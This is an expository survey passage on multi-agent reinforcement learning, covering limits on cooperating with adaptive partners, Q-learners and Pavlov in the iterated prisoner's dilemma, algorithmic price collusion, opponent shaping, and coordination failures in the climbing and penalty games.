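A designer might care less about reaching equilibrium than about building a learner that does well with any partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) examines whether a learner can always earn as much in the long run as its best fixed action would have earned, given how the partner would have reacted to that action.

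No independent learner can guarantee collaboration with every partner, for the trivial reason that some partners permanently stop cooperating after a single action. Suppose one partner cooperates only as long as the learner has never played B, and another only as long as it has never played A. Whichever action the learner tries first, it permanently loses the cooperation of one of them.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider "open-ended" partners, who forgive past play. If the learner commits to one action for good, its average payoff must approach a value that depends only on that action. The game is also simple. Each player picks one of N actions, and the learner gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Even so, for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with whom the learner falls short of its best fixed action by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round. This shortfall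 is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

Constructing this partner requires knowing the learner's algorithm. Suppose the algorithm eventually settles on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, it favours the action the learner was least likely to settle on. It repeats that action whenever the learner has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The learner has probably settled on a different action, so it matches the partner only once in N rounds on average, although the favoured action would have earned it 1 in every round. With ten actions, the learner loses an average of about 0.8 or more per round.

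If the learner never stops switching, the partner plays at random after each switch for so long that the learner will almost certainly switch again before the partner starts matching. Every action would earn 1 per round if the learner stayed with it, but the learner keeps switching too early. Longer trials don't help, since the partner can predict their length and wait even longer.

An algorithm could also choose at random whether to settle or keep switching. The partner then uses whichever strategy lowers the learner's payoff more. It may be impossible to write a program that plays this partner, because the program might have to determine whether the learner will ever switch again. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable partner that forgives.

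Learners can succeed if the partner is also "flexible", meaning that a trial of some fixed length is enough to estimate an action's long-run payoff, whatever happened before. An algorithm that de Farias and Megiddo published in 2003 does well with all such partners. Tit-for-tat is flexible because it looks back only one round. Fictitious play is not flexible, and neither are many other learning rules that use the whole history. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, a partner using fictitious play may need to see another action more than 1,000 times before it responds, so a trial of 500 rounds would be misleading.

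Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest considering only rational partners, whose reactions are a best reply to some plausible belief about the learner. This would probably exclude the saboteur, at least if it shares the learner's payoffs, because playing at random lowers its own payoff as much as the learner's. They leave finding an algorithm with a guarantee under this assumption for future work.

The theorem doesn't prevent two simple learners from cooperating with each other. In the same matching game, suppose both players repeat their last action if it matched and otherwise pick at random. They match with probability 1/N each round until they first succeed, and then they keep matching forever. With ten actions, the first match takes ten rounds on average.

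### The equilibrium with the highest total payoff

Even when learners reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one. Celli and colleagues proved that in sequential games with two players and chance moves, or with three players, no efficient algorithm can find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is even roughly the highest possible, unless P = NP. Few researchers believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An efficient algorithm does exist for two-player games without chance moves.

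The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is false or y is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Player 1 can stay out of the game, which gives it a payoff of 1 and player 2 slightly more than −1, for a total just above zero. If player 1 enters, chance picks a clause and player 1 names one of the statements in it. Player 2 learns only which variable the statement is about, and declares that variable true or false. Each player gets 1 if the declaration makes the statement true, and 0 otherwise.

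The three clauses "x is true", "x is false or y is true" and "x is false or y is false" can't all be satisfied at once, so the players can succeed in at most two cases out of three. If they enter, they could earn 2/3 each, which is far more in total than if player 1 stays out. But player 1 is guaranteed 1 by staying out, so it stays out in every equilibrium. Without the third clause, making x and y both true satisfies the other two, and the best equilibrium gives each player 1. An algorithm that could find a roughly optimal equilibrium could therefore be used to determine whether a set of clauses can all be satisfied.

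Such games may be rare in practice, since CFR-Jr usually came close to the best total payoff in Celli and colleagues' own tests.

The situation is worse in games with many players and a short description. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games with a total payoff above the worst possible. Simple learning rules still reach some equilibrium quickly, but with no guarantee of its quality. The paper does give an efficient algorithm for finding a near-optimal correlated equilibrium in "aggregative" games, where a player's payoff depends on its own action and a summary of everyone's actions. A single round of sharing a resource can be such a game if each player cares only about its own use and the total.

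Linear programming can efficiently find the best coarse correlated equilibrium of a single two-player matrix game. This is harder for independent learners because they can't correlate their actions within a round, so T rounds of learning produce a mixture of at most T pairs of independent strategies. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) proved that, unless P = NP, computationally efficient learners need roughly n rounds to get very close to the best equilibrium in some games where each player has n actions. This is a mild obstacle, since a player needs n rounds just to try every action once.

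### Games too small to be hard

These theorems all concern the hardest games in families that grow without limit. A game with few actions can still be hard if it has many stages. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved a hardness result for equilibria that prescribe a fixed distribution over joint actions for each stage. It holds for two players with two actions each, even if only one player influences which stage comes next. Their proof builds a logic circuit out of stages, where the probability of an action at a stage represents the value of a variable. They also note that no-regret learning finds an equilibrium efficiently in these games if the players may instead draw a random seed at the start and use it throughout.

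The difficulty of finding an equilibrium in the microgrid, which has thousands of stages, doesn't explain the poor results there. CFR did just as badly when it started with an equilibrium of the one-day game, and FolkEgal easily computed the much better schedule.

The theorems explain even less about the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always defect already have no external regret, so the difficulty of reaching low regret is irrelevant to them. Loftin and Oliehoek's general bound is zero with two actions. In the two-action matching game, a learner that never stops switching can still lose about half of the payoff, but only when its partner is designed around its algorithm.

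Finding a good equilibrium isn't hard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either. A player that remembers only the previous joint action has 16 strategies that never randomize, so a computer can check all 256 pairs almost instantly.

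## The prisoner's dilemma with memory: when learners cooperate and when they do not

Some of those 256 pairs sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough, but experiments with independent learners have ended anywhere from constant defection to almost constant cooperation.

### Policies that remember one round

A one-step-memory policy chooses between cooperating (C) and defecting (D) by looking only at the previous joint action. Five of the sixteen matter here.

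| Policy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D |
| **Pavlov** | C | D | D | C |
| **Lose-shift** | D | D | D | C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | D | C | D |

Pavlov is also called "win-stay, lose-shift". With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a Pavlov player repeats its last action after earning 3 or 4 and switches after earning 0 or 1.

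With these payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation if γ is above 1/3, as the first section showed. Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round. A player who defects against a Pavlov partner gets 4 instead of 3. If the player then follows Pavlov again, both defect in the next round, getting 1 each, and cooperate after that. The player gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so defecting is worse than cooperating if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2.

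For other payoffs, let T be what a lone defector gets, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if γ > (T − R)/(T − P), and Pavlov does if γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

Raising T from 4 to 5 gives the widely used payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Grim trigger now needs γ above 1/2, but Pavlov would need γ above 1, which is impossible. A player who always defects against Pavlov gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so any player who discounts the future prefers to defect.

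Grim trigger can sustain cooperation under a stronger temptation to defect than Pavlov can, but it can't recover from mistakes. One accidental defection ends cooperation for good, whereas two Pavlov players resume cooperating two rounds later. Learners make such mistakes often because they explore.

After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2 each per round. A patient player would do better by forgiving the defection and returning to 3, so retaliating is not its best response. According to *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025), always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are the only one-step-memory policies that can be stable for a Q-learner playing against its own policy.

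### Policy-gradient learners that still defected

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes an early test that trained pairs of policy-gradient learners with one-step memory. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained w, which the researchers varied, and its partner lost 1.5w. To favour cooperation, each game started as if both players had just cooperated. The game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, which acts like a discount factor of 0.95.

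If w is 1.5, for example, the thresholds for grim trigger and Pavlov are again 1/3 and 1/2, far below 0.95. But the learners cooperated reliably only when w was 0.5. At that value, a player gets less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

A likely reason is that neither learner rewards cooperation at the start, which is probably also why the two copies of the maze learner with memory defected. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 1 now, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 3 in the next round. If we count only that next round, cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 1/(3γ), or about 0.35 when γ is 0.95. When learners start out ignoring the last round, the increase is far below that, so both move towards defection.

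The payoffs may also have made it harder. With w at 1.5, a lone cooperator loses 2.25, more than twice what mutual cooperation pays.

Models of evolution often produce cooperation in this game. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that a few tit-for-tat players can spread through a population of defectors, since each loses only one round to a defector but cooperates for a long time with another tit-for-tat player. Two learners who adjust their policies in small steps have no equivalent way to change together.

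### From defection to Pavlov with one shared table

Bertrand and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners can move together from always defecting to Pavlov. This is the strongest evidence that Q-learning can escape mutual defection. In their setup, both players choose actions from a single shared table, which the algorithm updates from the first player's experience.

The path is easy to follow with numbers. Take the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that nobody explores. The table starts with these values:

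| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **After both cooperated** | 25 | 26 |
| **After both defected** | 15 | 16 |

Suppose defecting also has the higher value after the two mixed outcomes, so the policy is always defect. The game starts as if both players had just defected. From there, the path has three phases:

1. Both players keep defecting. Each round lowers the 16 a little towards 10, which is the value of getting 1 forever. After 19 rounds it drops below 15, and both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection. The policy is now lose-shift.
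2. Both players cooperate, and the 15 rises to 16.1 because they get 3 and reach a state with a value of 26. In that state they still defect, which lowers the 26 to 24.95. Cooperating after mutual cooperation has a value of 25, so it is now the better choice, and the policy is Pavlov.
3. The players have just defected, so they both cooperate, and then they go on cooperating. The 25 climbs towards 30, the value of getting 3 forever.

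The starting values have to be optimistic for this to work. The value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above 10, or the falling value of defecting would never drop below it. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above 19.5, which is what the value of defecting after mutual cooperation approaches while the players alternate between cooperating and defecting. It must also start below 30, so that it doesn't fall once the players cooperate. The theorem sets two more limits on the starting values after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues broke one of the theorem's main conditions in simulations, the players did not reach Pavlov.

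By the theorem, players who explore very probably reach either Pavlov or lose-shift if they explore rarely and learn slowly enough. This result is weaker because two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round.

The simulations also used a mild dilemma. The payoffs were 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, so a lone defector gained only 0.2 and, against Pavlov, lost 1.6 in the next round. With these payoffs, Pavlov sustains cooperation whenever γ is above 0.125, and γ was 0.6. Even so, the players never learned to cooperate when they explored 20% of the time.

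Bertrand and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Because they couldn't set the network's starting values directly, they first trained it against a partner that acted at random. This taught the network to defect but also made its values optimistic, because a random partner cooperates half the time. In the example above, defecting has a value of 25 against a random partner and 10 against a defector. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. Over five runs, it typically reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

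The shared table matters because it makes both players switch in the same round. Suppose each player has its own table and only player 1 starts cooperating after mutual defection. Player 1 gets 0. If the state it reaches has a value of 16, its estimate for cooperating falls from 15 to 14.94, just below its estimate for defecting, so it goes back to defecting. Two players with separate tables and the same starting values would keep choosing the same actions as long as neither explored, but any random difference could make their choices diverge.

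The players are therefore not fully independent, and Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on this. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which players with separate tables kept changing policies but still played Pavlov most of the time.

### Q-learners with separate tables

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem for learners with separate tables. It concerns strict equilibria, in which any deviation leaves the deviator worse off. If the players' tables start close enough to the values of such an equilibrium, and the learning rates are small enough, the players very probably keep to it. Always defect is a strict equilibrium, and so is Pavlov when γ is above its threshold. The theorem therefore explains why either pattern would last once the learners had reached it, but not which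 one they will reach.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, measured which pattern the learners reach. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with separate Q-tables and one-step memory in each of twelve versions of the game. A lone defector always got 50, a lone cooperator 12 and two defectors 25 each, while two cooperators got 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the version. The learners explored less over time, and training ended when neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The table shows how often the trained learners cooperated, followed by the rate for people in laboratory experiments with the same payoffs.

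| Payoff for mutual cooperation | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32** | 0%, people 8% | 0%, people 19% | 9%, people 36% | 38%, people 52% |
| **40** | 0%, people 21% | 0.4%, people 60% | 39%, people 80% | 55%, people 83% |
| **48** | 3%, people 45% | 31%, people 68% | 66%, people 89% | 60%, people 88% |

The thresholds explain only part of this. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only when γ is above 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three payoffs, respectively. Pavlov can't sustain it when the payoff is 32, and needs γ above 0.67 and 0.09 for the other two. So when the payoff for mutual cooperation is 40 and γ is 0.75, both policies are equilibria, but the Q-learners almost never cooperated, while people cooperated in 60% of rounds.

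When mutual cooperation gave each player 48 and γ was at least 0.9, the most common policy was lose-shift. It isn't an equilibrium, since a player who always defects against it gets 50 every other round. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the learners reach it much as they do in the first phase of Bertrand and colleagues' path. The low payoff from mutual defection leads both learners to start cooperating after it at about the same time, and they get a good payoff for doing so. If they underestimate the payoff from exploiting each other, they may still be playing lose-shift when exploration ends.

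More exploration increased cooperation only where the incentive to cooperate was already strong. In the baseline, each table entry got about 20 random tries. With 1,000 tries, cooperation rose from 60% to 91% in the version with a payoff of 48 and γ = 0.95, and from 55% to 85% with a payoff of 40. But with a payoff of 32, it fell from 38% to 8%. In the more favourable versions, Pavlov became the most common policy as exploration increased.

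These learners' initial values corresponded to about 6 points a round, far less than the 25 they would get from mutual defection, so cooperation doesn't require optimism at the start. However, heavy exploration early on may have had a similar effect to optimistic initial values. While both players act almost at random, their estimates should rise towards the value of playing against someone who cooperates half the time. This would also explain why the slowest learners did badly, since they may not have had time to become optimistic before exploration faded. In the more favourable versions, about 70% of learners with a learning rate of 0.05 ended up always defecting, compared with around 20% at higher rates.

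Remembering more than one round made little difference to cooperation. Across all the settings that Kasberger and colleagues tried, a two-round memory raised cooperation by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and a three-round memory by 0.2. They also cite work in which Q-learners with no memory cooperate periodically because their estimates become coupled.

Changing partners made a much larger difference. When groups of ten learners switched partners after each game, they cooperated less than 10% of the time unless γ was 0.95 and mutual cooperation paid at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

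### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Economists study Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma partly because firms use learning programs to set prices. Two sellers earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. Cooperation between the sellers, which economists call collusion, is bad for customers.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two Q-learners in a simulated market learned to charge high prices. After one seller undercut the other, prices fell and then gradually rose again, so the punishment was temporary, as it is with Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only if several competitors had adopted it.

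Training time is one reason to doubt that such sellers could learn to collude in a real market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) notes that Calvano and colleagues' learners needed about 1.5 million rounds. If sellers changed their prices every 15 minutes, as they can on Amazon, that many rounds would take about 43 years.

A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the program would then compete against a rival it had never trained with. Luo and colleagues found that, if neither adapts, two Q-learners trained separately can earn less than under ordinary competition. Earlier studies they cite found that collusion can fade when trained programs are paired with new partners, and can return after about 40,000 rounds, which is more than a year if prices change every 15 minutes.

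Luo and colleagues therefore asked which program a firm would choose to deploy. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting policies by how much they colluded with their training partners and how well they did against a rival who tried to exploit them. A firm could pick one of three types of policy and one of three learning rates, or start from scratch. The researchers simulated the possible match-ups over 10,000 rounds, or about three months, and looked for equilibria in the firms' choices. They measured the outcome with an index:

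Collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% under full competition and 100% if the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the index reached about 70% in an equilibrium where both deployed a collusive but exploitable policy with a fast learning rate. It was about 50% in another equilibrium, where the sellers randomized among several options. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80%.

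Collusion was weaker when both sellers had a cost of 0.8, because undercutting became more attractive. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The lower-cost seller chose a competitive policy and had little reason to change it. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 76% even when one seller's cost was twice the other's. However, their two sellers used the same learning settings and didn't choose what to deploy.

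Optimistic starting values also mattered here. When firms could choose less optimistic values, they did so in equilibrium, and the index fell. An optimistic seller adapts readily to a cooperative rival, which also makes it easier to exploit.

Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their trained pairs. High prices in these simulations may therefore not depend on the kind of punishment that the folk theorem relies on, and a rival who recognized this could exploit it. However, the analysis assumes that each firm knows its rival's costs and chooses its program rationally, and real firms may do neither.

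### Training with a mixed pool of partners

New partners reduced cooperation among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners. But in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the right mix of partners can increase cooperation among learners that adapt during a game.

Their learners were sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of the game as input. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Pavlov can't sustain cooperation with these payoffs at any discount factor below 1, so this is a harder test than Bertrand and colleagues' simulations. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against one-step-memory policies with random probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of partner it had.

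Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was independent learning with a standard policy-gradient method called A2C. In the other, the learner trains a model p to predict the actions, observations and rewards in its games, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. It then picks action a after history h with probability

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(β Q̂(h, a)),

where Q̂ is the total reward that the simulations predict and β sets how strongly the learner favours actions with higher predicted rewards.

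Learners that trained against a mix of simple policies and other learners came to cooperate with each other under both training methods. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple policies, the learners ended up defecting. The learners also defected when the pool stayed mixed but each was told at the start who its partner was. Since the game and the training methods were the same, the difference seems to come from having to work out the partner's behaviour during play.

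The explanation that Weis and colleagues give comes from research on opponent shaping, in which a learner takes into account how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. An ordinary policy-gradient learner improves its own return J₁(θ₁, θ₂) while treating the partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. In the method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, the learner instead improves

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∇_θ₂ J₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

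which is its return after the partner has taken a learning step of size η. This requires an assumption about how the partner learns, and the assumption is wrong if the partner is shaping too. Other methods avoid the formula by letting a slow learner observe many updates of a fast one, but the designer then has to decide which learner is which. Piche and colleagues (2025) have since applied opponent shaping to large language models.

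Shaping an ordinary learner tends to lead to extortion. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 has cooperated and never after player 2 has defected. If player 2 always defects, both players soon get 1 per round. If player 2 always cooperates, it averages about 2.1 per round and player 1 averages about 3.3. A patient player 2 will therefore learn to cooperate, even though player 1 takes most of the gain.

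Weis and colleagues tested in three steps whether this could explain their result:

1. They trained a learner only against the simple policies. It learned to recognize its partner's policy within a game and to switch to a good response.
2. They froze that learner and trained a new one against it. The new learner found that it could extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best response, and earned the larger share of the rewards.
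3. They paired two extorting learners. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced this across games.

The example with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows why two extorters might become cooperative. If each cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other cooperates and never after it defects, they soon defect forever and get 1 each. Either could raise its average to about 2.1 by always cooperating. Both therefore have a reason to cooperate more, and doing so leaves less to extort.

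This also explains the two versions that ended in defection. Without the simple policies, a learner has no reason to develop the ability to adapt during a game. A learner that knows from the start which partner it has doesn't need that ability either, because it can learn a separate response to each one. In both cases, the learner doesn't adapt during a game, so its partner can't shape its behavior.

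The third step was less reliable with A2C than with the predictive method. The A2C learners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later collapsed into defection. All the games had exactly 100 rounds, so rational players would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks treat a game of this length as if it had no end, but a more capable learner might not.

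## Failing to coordinate even when interests are identical

Independent learners can settle on a poor joint action even when they all receive exactly the same payoff and, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, none can gain at another's expense. This happens because each learner judges an action by its average payoff across whatever the others happened to do at the time.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that researchers still use as a test. Two players each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell. The last column shows the average payoff for each of the row player's actions if the partner picks all three equally often.

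| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, use the same game with the actions in a different order.

The players do best if both choose A. At the start, however, each faces a partner who is trying actions at random. Against such a partner, the row player averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from A and 3.67 from C. The column player averages −6.33 from A, −5.67 from B and 1.67 from C, so both players come to prefer C. These averages are correct for a random partner, but they don't show how well A does when the partner also chooses it. Preferring an action that does tolerably against many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action is called relative overgeneralization. If the partner divides its other choices equally between B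 and C, the row player should choose A only when the partner chooses A more than 65% of the time.

Claus and Boutilier simulated two Q-learners that explored less and less over time. The players first settled on C and C, earning 5 each. The column player then learned that B earns 6 against C, and the row player also switched to B, which raised the payoff to 7. They stayed there because a player who switches from B to A alone lowers the payoff from 7 to −30. They can reach 11, the payoff when both play A, only by switching in the same round.

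Exploration rarely makes both players switch to A at the same time. If each player explores in 10% of rounds and then picks one of the three actions at random, both choose A together about once in 900 rounds. Nearly every time one of them tries A, the other is still playing B, so each player's estimate for A settles near −28.

Claus and Boutilier argue that independent learners with identical interests will almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but explore less and less. Leaving a poor equilibrium takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as they explore less.

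### Penalty games

In the climbing game, the players at least improve from 5 to 7. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example where they can't improve at all one at a time:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 | −3.33 |
| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 | −4.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

Against a random partner, C again looks best, so both players choose it and get 4 instead of 10. A player who switched alone would get 0. A single program controlling both players could pick the cell with the highest payoff.

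Relative overgeneralization requires an alternative that is safer than the best action, like hunting hares in the stag hunt. A large penalty for mismatches isn't enough. Suppose there are two actions, and the players get 100 if both choose the first, 0 if both choose the second and −50 if they differ. Choosing the second action together is a bad equilibrium, but the first still looks better against a random partner because each action is equally likely to incur the penalty.

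In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, even players who know which actions are good still have to agree on one of them. Both players get 10 if they both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if they both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, both get a negative payoff k, and they get 0 for every other combination. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, A and C each have an average payoff of (10 + k)/3 and B has 2/3, so B looks best when k is below −8. In the simulations, the players reached 10 less often as the penalty grew.

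Seeing the partner's actions helped surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested "joint-action learners", which observe the partner's actions and estimate a separate value for every joint action. They can learn that the reward is 10 when both agents choose A. But when choosing an action, they weight these values by how often the partner has played each action, which gives much the same average as an independent learner's.

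Claus and Boutilier then tested other ways for these learners to explore, using a version of the game with a penalty of −10. When the learners judged each action by its best possible payoff, A and C both looked worth 10, so the players kept mismatching. They reached 10 every time when they instead multiplied that best payoff by the estimated chance that their partner would play the matching action.

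### Exactly K out of N

With more players, coordination can fail even when everyone knows what the group needs. Suppose a resource can serve exactly K of N players, and the whole group gets nothing if more or fewer claim it. If each player independently claims it with probability p, the chance of success is

P = C(N, K) pᴷ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴷ,

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K players out of N. This is highest at p = K/N, when the expected number of claims is exactly K. Even then, the chance is only 0.39 for one player out of ten, 0.27 for three out of ten and 0.08 for 50 out of 100.

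The formula assumes that all players use the same probability. If K particular players always claim the resource and the others never do, the group always succeeds. Independent learners can develop such roles, and with a common payoff, the players who never claim the resource lose nothing by it. But fixed roles don't help when the players who should claim the resource change from round to round.

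*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) tested a task of this kind with six players. In each round, every player privately saw a random number between 0 and 1. The team scored 1 if exactly the two players with the highest numbers acted, and −1 otherwise. A fixed pair would be correct in one round out of 15 on average. If each player instead acts whenever its own number is above 2/3, exactly two players act with probability 0.329, and those two always have the highest numbers.

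Gupta and colleagues trained seven existing methods, including independent Q-learners, in five runs of 3 million rounds each. Success rates ranged from 23.2% for QMIX, which trains the players centrally but lets them act separately, to 45.0% for DCG. Gupta and colleagues attribute DCG's higher score to randomness and effects of central training, but DCG also lets players exchange messages before they act, so the limit of 0.329 need not apply to it.

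The paper's own method, Action-Graph Policies (AGP), succeeded in 95.7% of rounds. AGP represents each player's possible actions as nodes in a network and passes information between all the nodes before anyone acts. Each player then chooses its action using its own number and a summary of what its nodes received. In a harder version, the team lost another 0.5 if two players with numbers less than 0.1 apart both acted. AGP still succeeded about 96% of the time, while the other methods did much worse than before.

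When Gupta and colleagues cut the links between different players' actions, AGP did no better than independent learners. The links matter because they carry information that depends on the sender's number, so the other players can learn whether their own numbers are among the two highest. AGP therefore solves the problem by letting players communicate as they act, which independent learners can't do.

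### Finding a sequence of joint moves

Seven independent learners with six actions each need only 42 table entries in total for a single stage. These small tables save memory, but the learners must still find the right combination among 279,936 joint actions.

Coordinating on a sequence of actions is even harder. Suppose two microgrid players each choose among four actions every hour for L hours. Only one of the sixteen joint actions is correct each hour, and the players are rewarded only if they choose correctly every hour. If they choose at random, they succeed with probability (1/16)ᴸ. On average, they need 4,096 days to find a three-hour sequence and about a million days to find a five-hour one.

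Learners with established habits take much longer. If each explores 10% of the time by picking one of its four actions at random, it chooses a particular unfamiliar action with probability 0.025. Two learners do so together once in 1,600 tries on average. If all three hours require such a change, they need about 4 billion days to find the sequence.

Players search much faster if each correct hour earns its own reward, because they can then learn one hour at a time, and the search time grows roughly in proportion to L.

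Finding the right sequence doesn't guarantee that learners will keep to it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tested a two-step game in which player 1 first chooses between a safe path and a risky one. The risky path gives the best payoff if both players then choose the same action. Plain Q-learners found the best outcome in all 200 trials when there was no penalty for mismatches, but in only 6% of trials when the penalty was −100. Random play reaches the best outcome a quarter of the time in both versions, so the learners must have encountered it often, but the penalties made the risky path look bad on average.

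### Why independent learners miscoordinate

Matignon and colleagues name five obstacles for independent learners with a common payoff, and tested which algorithms overcome them:

- In a "Pareto-selection" problem, there are several equally good equilibria, and mixing them gives a worse result. In the penalty game, this happens when one player chooses A and the other C.
- A "shadowed" equilibrium is riskier to leave alone than some other joint action. In the climbing game, a player who leaves the best equilibrium can bring the payoff down to −30, while a player who leaves C and C gets at least 0.
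- Non-stationarity is the moving-target problem from the first section.
- Random payoffs make it hard to tell bad luck from a change in the partner's behaviour.
- "Alter-exploration" means that one player's random tries disturb what the others learn. If each of n players explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.05, this is about 10% with two players and 40% with ten.

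These obstacles often occur together. In a penalty game for several players, Matignon and colleagues made one of the lesser payoffs random. Plain Q-learners reached the best outcome in all trials with two players and in 98% with three, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five, even though the larger groups played more rounds. Without the random payoff, they reached the best outcome in every trial.

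However, coordination isn't always difficult in a large group. In another test, 270 simulated actuators on a surface had to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners brought it there in about 20 steps, although the best route takes about three and their policies were still unstable. Matignon and colleagues point out that no more than 16 actuators affect the object at any moment, so most don't have to coordinate with one another.

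### Giving bad payoffs less weight

Since averaging makes the best action look bad, one remedy is to give good payoffs more weight than bad ones. The most extreme version is distributed Q-learning, proposed by Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller in 2000, which never lowers an estimate. Once both players in the climbing game have happened to choose A at the same time, each values A at 11, however many times A later yields −30. Each player also changes its policy only when it finds an improvement, which prevents switching between equally good equilibria. The method provably finds the best joint behaviour when the players share a common payoff and the game has no randomness.

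Hysteretic learning is less extreme. It lowers estimates too, but more slowly than it raises them. If δ is the new evidence, meaning the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the update is

Q ← Q + α(δ − Q) if δ ≥ Q, and Q ← Q + β(δ − Q) otherwise,

with β smaller than α. In the climbing game, Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

We can calculate what this does against a random partner. The estimate for action A settles where the upward and downward pulls balance, at 10(11 − Q) = (Q − 0) + (Q + 30), which gives Q ≈ 6.7. The same calculation gives the row player 3.3 for B and 5.4 for C. A now looks best to both players, and once both start choosing it, their estimates for A rise towards 11. In this game, both players prefer A from the start only if α is more than seven times β.

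Lenient learning, developed by Liviu Panait and colleagues, reduces the learner's optimism over time. The learner ignores many low payoffs early on, when its partners are still exploring and most of their choices are poor. Each time it takes an action, it becomes less lenient towards that action, so its later estimates are more accurate. A simple form of early leniency is to keep only the highest of every three payoffs from an action. Against a partner that chooses at random in the climbing game, the row player would then value A at 6.6 and C at 5.5 on average.

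Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because the settings were too hard to tune. The table shows how often, over 500 trials, the other methods had learned the best joint action by the end of a trial. The penalty was −100. A dash means the combination was not tested.

| | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random payoff | Climbing game, all payoffs random |
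|---|---|---|---|---|
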